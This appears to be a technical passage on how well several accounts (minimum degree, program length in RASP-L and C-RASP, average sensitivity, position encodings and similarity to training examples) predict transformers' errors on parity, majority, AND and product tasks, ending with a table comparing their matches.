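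When a model reasons in writing, the length of its reasoning becomes a measure of difficulty. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, study a simplified model of a transformer that limits how much information can pass from one part of the input to the next. If a string of bits is cut in two at any point, finding the parity of the whole string requires passing only one bit to the second part, the parity of the first. Finding the majority requires passing whether ones or zeros are ahead in the first part and by how much, which takes more information as the string grows.

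If each step can pass on only a fixed amount of information, majority therefore requires more steps. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to input length. In their experiments, GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens for majority grew about linearly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Performance dropped substantially when they limited the models to too few tokens.

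The theorem is consistent with the good results on finding the most frequent symbol without written steps. It applies to networks that get every input right, including near ties, while Zhou and colleagues tested random sequences. In a random string of 1,001 bits, the counts of 0s and 1s differ by only one about 5% of the time, so a rough estimate of their proportions is usually enough to identify the majority.

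In the simplified model, parity is easy and majority is hard, but the experiments on length found the opposite. Transformers without written steps could find the most frequent symbol in longer inputs but failed to compute parity on them. GPT-5.2's error on 11000 must therefore have some cause other than a limit on how much information can pass along the string.

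## Other predictors tested on the same cases

The degree rule predicts the same result on longer inputs for parity as for finding the most frequent symbol, but transformers generalize to longer inputs only on the second task. Several other accounts of what a network learns from incomplete data have been proposed. Some concern the length of the program that would do the task, the function's sensitivity to single-bit changes, or how the network handles positions. Another predicts that the network copies the answers of similar training examples. Most of these accounts don't include a rule for calculating a particular wrong answer, so we have to supply one before comparing them with the degree rule.

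### Program length

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- **Realizability:** a single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** the solution is a short program in RASP-L.
- **Diversity:** no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

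A RASP-L program is a fixed list of steps without loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Some steps apply a function at each position separately. Others imitate attention by selecting the current or earlier positions that pass a test and returning the mean, minimum or maximum of their values. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

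We can also predict errors by finding the shortest program that fits the training data and running it on the withheld inputs. For the AND of 20 bits, that program is a one-line search for a 0, and it gives the right answer on the withheld inputs, as the transformer did. For the product of two bits with one of them frozen, copying the other bit takes a shorter program than fetching both and multiplying them, so program length and degree give the same prediction in this case.

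For the ternary product, program length predicts that a model will learn the minimum of the two factors, as Pushkin and colleagues' transformer did. The minimum fits every training example, and a program can compute it in one attention step that selects the two active positions and returns the smaller value. The true product and x₁ + x₂ − 1 each need a further step.

The same program also fits the two-bit product when the pattern (−1, −1) is missing from training, and it outputs −1 on that pattern. Abbe and colleagues' transformers gave about −3, as the degree rule predicts. Ma and colleagues' smaller networks typically gave about −1.4, which is closer to the minimum's output of −1.

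These forecasts extend the conjecture beyond its scope, which is longer inputs and transformers that generate text from left to right. They also depend on RASP-L having a minimum operation. Zhou and colleagues chose the language's operations by hand and concede that some of its restrictions "may seem somewhat contrived". They expect that finding the shortest program is intractable in general, so a known short program might not be the shortest. The number of lines also doesn't always reflect how hard a program is for a transformer, because a single layer can sometimes carry out several lines.

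### Programs that count

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no short program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses C-RASP, a better-defined language. Its programs can test which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that pass a test, and add, subtract or compare counts. Majority needs only two counts and a comparison. C-RASP has no operation for the remainder after division by 2, and Huang and colleagues prove that its other operations can't compute parity at every length. They also prove that the transformers covered by their theory can't copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of unlimited length.

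Their main theorem describes an idealized learner that is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit these inputs and can take inputs of up to n symbols, it selects one that nearly minimizes a penalty on the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights, among other things. If the task has a C-RASP program, the selected transformer gives the correct output for every input up to length n, once n is large enough.

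The theorem guarantees success on tasks that have a C-RASP program, but the evidence for failure on other tasks comes mainly from experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had 101 to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

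For regular languages, we no longer have to search for a program by hand, because *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that decides whether one exists. We can use the algorithm to predict whether a network will generalize, but not which wrong answers the network will give if it fails.

The closest counterpart of the minimum-degree interpolator is the minimum-complexity interpolator in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025). It tries possible descriptions of the target in order of increasing complexity and returns the first that fits every training string. Chen, Ma and Li prove that no other learner can guarantee success from shorter training strings.

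The training length that the rule "choose the simplest program that fits" needs depends on the language we use to describe functions. If we use finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough for a target with c states. Parity has two states, so strings of up to two bits would be enough. Transformers that don't write out intermediate steps fail to extend parity to longer strings even after training on strings of up to 40 bits, so the number of states is a poor measure of simplicity for transformers. The rule therefore predicts little until we specify the language.

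Even with the right language, it can be hard to determine how long the training strings must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves an upper limit on this length for one-layer transformers. The limit grows with the size of the weights, the number of different symbols and the accuracy required. One term contains the number of symbols to the sixth power, so doubling that number multiplies the term by 64. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program. If a network fails at length 100, we often can't determine from the theory whether longer training strings would have helped.

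### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually. The average sensitivity over all inputs is n for the parity of n bits, grows like √n for majority, and is 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that even before training, when their weights were still random, transformers had lower average sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. They then trained both kinds on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Both fitted the labels, and sensitivity rose in both during training, but it ended much lower in the transformers.

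Average sensitivity is closely related to degree. In the Fourier-Walsh expansion, changing bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains xᵢ and leaves the others alone. The change in output is therefore twice the sum of the weighted products that contain xᵢ. Its average square is four times the sum of their squared weights. For outputs of +1 and −1, each change in the output has a squared size of 4, so we divide by 4 to count the changes. Adding over all the bits counts each product once for every bit it contains, which gives

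average sensitivity = W₁ + 2W₂ + 3W₃ + … + nWₙ,

where Wₖ is the total squared weight at degree k. We can use the right-hand side as the definition for functions with other outputs.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) use this formula to connect the degree profile to training. They prove that if a transformer computes a function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, tiny random changes to its weights will substantially change its outputs on long inputs. Training would therefore have to find the right weights almost exactly to extend parity to long inputs. The theorem does not imply this difficulty for majority, whose average sensitivity grows only as √n.

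Experiments tested the theorem's prediction on transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. As inputs got longer, small weight changes had a growing effect on the parity networks, but their effect on the majority networks changed little. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and covers only transformers in which every position can attend to all the others. It describes solutions but doesn't prove which one training will reach.

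*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs on which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. Parity has no such inputs. Neither does the function that copies the first bit, although its average sensitivity is only 1, so a low average doesn't guarantee that such inputs exist. In the paper's experiments, transformers still learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this should fail, so it can't be used to predict an error on a 15-bit or 20-bit input.

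### Where low sensitivity and low degree disagree

We can make predictions from sensitivity by choosing the interpolator with the lowest average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin don't propose this rule, but it uses their measure the way the degree rule uses the degree profile.

In the two-bit case, x₀x₁ has an average sensitivity of 2, and so does x₀ + x₁ − 1. A mixture with leakage α has an average sensitivity of

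2(1 − α)² + 2α²,

which is lowest at α = 1/2. The least sensitive interpolator is therefore halfway between the two functions, and it outputs −1 on the missing pattern, compared with −3 for the degree rule. Unlike the degree rule, average sensitivity trades weight at high degrees against weight at lower ones.

In general, the least sensitive interpolator gives each missing input the average of the outputs for the inputs that differ from it by one bit. Its outputs therefore stay within the range of the training answers. It can't output −3 if every training answer is +1 or −1, so Abbe and colleagues' result favours the degree rule.

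Their cyclic sum of 15 three-bit products is a stronger test, because its training answers cover a wider range. On the withheld inputs, the averaging condition shrinks or reverses each product, which changes it by 6/(3 + 2j) times its original size, where j is the number of its bits outside the missing pattern. One product has j = 0, two have j = 1, two have j = 2 and ten have j = 3. The forecast for the squared error, averaged over all inputs, is then

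(2² + 2(6/5)² + 2(6/7)² + 10(2/3)²)/8 ≈ 1.6.

The degree rule predicts 8.0, and Abbe and colleagues measured 8.14 ± 0.9. Ma and colleagues' average of 4.00 is also above 1.6, but it is weaker evidence because their results varied so much between seeds.

The two rules also differ when a bit is frozen. If the target is x₀x₁ and x₀ is always +1 in training, the least sensitive interpolator has a leakage of 1/3 and outputs x₁/3 when x₀ is −1, while the degree rule predicts x₁. Abbe and colleagues' transformers mostly had a leakage near zero, so the sensitivity rule predicts the output's sign correctly but not its size.

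The AND of 20 bits favours sensitivity over minimum degree as a predictor. With outputs of +1 and −1, this function has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, because almost every input contains several 0s, so changing one bit doesn't change the output. The AND of the first 15 bits is 24 times as sensitive. The minimum-degree interpolator, which subtracts a fixed amount for each 0 among the first 15 bits, has an average sensitivity of 15. If the answers are coded as 1 and 0, the least sensitive interpolator outputs about 0.07 on the new inputs, close to the correct 0, while the degree rule predicts 1.

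When an input digit can take more than two values, we have to decide what counts as a small change. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) criticises average sensitivity partly because it is hard to extend beyond bits. For the ternary product, if a digit can change to either of the other two values, the least sensitive interpolator outputs −1/4 for (0, 0), −1/2 for the two mixed pairs and −3/4 for (−1, −1). If a digit can change only to a neighbouring value, the outputs are −1/3, −2/3 and −2/3. The transformer output about 0, −1 and −1, so neither version matches.

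### Untrained and misaligned positions

A network can also fail because a test input puts symbols in positions where the network has never learned to use them. The vector that encodes such a position may be untrained, or training may have fitted it to a different part of the problem. This account predicts that errors will appear when the test layout differs from the training layout and disappear once training covers the new positions, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the network will give.

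It explains well why Shintani's network failed on padded sums, where extra zeros moved almost every character.

Training every position vector isn't always enough for a model to generalize to longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues trained them all by packing and shifting problems, and their models did generalize when finding the most frequent symbol, but not on ordinary addition or parity.

Huang and colleagues describe in more detail which uses of position carry over to longer inputs. Their theorem allows position vectors that repeat at regular intervals and attention that depends on the distance between two nearby positions. Adding long numbers requires more than this, because the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers.

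Without position information, C-RASP has no program for the language of strings that contain only an even number of a's. It has one if position vectors can repeat every two places, because the network can then compare the first and last positions to see whether the length is even. Huang and colleagues' experiments matched both predictions. The parity of a bit string also depends on whether a number is even, but that number depends on which positions contain a 1. Repeating position vectors don't provide this information, and parity has no C-RASP program even with them.

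The idealized learner in Huang and colleagues' theorem is also penalized for attention between distant positions. Without this penalty, two positions that never occurred together in training could attend strongly to each other by accident. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that standard random starting weights have a similar effect in wide networks.

### Similarity to training examples

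The simplest similarity rule copies the answer of the closest training example, or averages the answers if several are equally close. As with Rule 150, it gets a missing parity pattern wrong, and including more distant examples doesn't help. If a three-bit pattern is missing, the three patterns that differ from it in one bit have the opposite parity, the three that differ in two bits have the same parity, and the one that differs in all three bits has the opposite parity. Gray proves that a weighted vote can favour the right answer only if it gives some distant patterns more weight than closer ones.

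Decision trees fail for a similar reason. A tree divides the inputs into groups by fixing some of the bits. The two parities would be equally common in the missing pattern's group if the pattern were present, so its absence gives the wrong answer a majority of one. If the group contains no training examples, the tree predicts the most common answer in the whole training set, which is also wrong.

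Gray shows that a network can't make the right examples closer in the embeddings that enter the first layer by learning different vectors for 0 and 1. If we compare patterns at the same place in the row, the squared distance between their embeddings is proportional to the number of bits that differ, whatever vectors the network learns.

Kernel regression can also forecast the size of the error. If similarity is again rʰ for inputs that differ in h bits, and the method fits the training answers exactly, a formula in Gray's proof gives an output for a missing pattern on k bits of

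1 − (1 + r)ᵏ

times the right answer. For two bits, this is −1.25 when r is 1/2 and approaches −3 as r approaches 1. In general it approaches −(2ᵏ − 1), which is the degree rule's forecast. A kernel whose similarity falls slowly with distance therefore makes almost the same prediction as the degree rule, while copying the nearest examples gives −1 times the right answer for every k.

Similarity-based predictions can differ by a factor of three even in the two-bit case. A kernel with r close to 1 gives about −3 in that case, matching Abbe and colleagues' result, while copying the nearest examples gives −1. On the ternary product, copying matches the transformer's outputs, but the kernel approaches x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is wrong.

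The nearest-example rule also fails on the AND. If the only 0 is among the last five bits, the closest training input is all ones, which differs by one bit, so the rule predicts 1. The transformer correctly answered 0.

### The accounts compared

In the table, "match" means the account predicts the observed result, "miss" means it predicts a different one, and "none" means it makes no prediction. An asterisk marks a prediction that researchers stated themselves. The other entries come from applying the rules above, using the nearest training example to represent similarity.

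| Case and observed result | Degree | Program length | Sensitivity | Positions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity, one pattern missing: about −3 | match* | miss | miss | none | miss |
| Two-bit parity, one bit frozen: network ignores that bit | match* | match | miss | none | match |
| AND of 20 bits: correct | miss* | match* | match | none | miss |
| Ternary product: minimum of the factors | miss* | match | miss | none | match |
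| Carry flag: hundreds digit shows only the carry | match | none | none | none | match |
| Padded layout: almost every sum wrong | miss | match | none | match | none |
| Long parity, all positions trained: no better than chance | match | match* | match* | miss | none |
| Most frequent symbol, all positions trained: correct on longer inputs | miss | match* | none | match | none |

Program length has the most matches, but the matches aren't equally informative. For long parity and the padded layout, it predicts only that the network will fail. The degree rule predicts a particular digit for the carry flag and a particular number in the two-bit case, and these predictions are easier to prove wrong. The padded layout counts as a miss for the degree rule only if the inputs are digits sorted by place value. If they are characters in a string, the rule makes no prediction.

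The two-bit product with a missing pattern is the only row in which the degree rule alone matches. The shortest program, the least sensitive interpolator and the nearest examples all give −1. Ma and colleagues' outputs of about −1.4 are a problem for the degree rule because they are closer to −1 than to its prediction. The cyclic sum supports the degree rule more strongly. Abbe and colleagues measured a squared error of 8.14 there, while sensitivity predicts 1.6 and averaging the nearest training examples predicts about 1.1.

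For AND, program length and sensitivity predict the correct answer, while the degree rule and the nearest example predict the same wrong one. For the ternary product, only program length and the nearest example predict the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues used the same method to train models on parity and on finding the most frequent symbol, so the two tasks are most useful when compared with each other. Only the most-frequent-symbol task extended to longer inputs, and neither the degree rule nor untrained positions can explain why. Program length predicts the difference, because a program can find the most frequent symbol by comparing counts, but it needs more than counting to determine whether a total is even.

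The degree rule would be much easier to tell apart from the other predictors if the missing pattern involved more than two bits. For the parity of four bits with one pattern missing, the degree rule predicts −15 times the right answer, while the least sensitive interpolator and the nearest examples both give −1 times the right answer. Even with a leakage of 0.4, the degree rule would predict −8.6 times the right answer.
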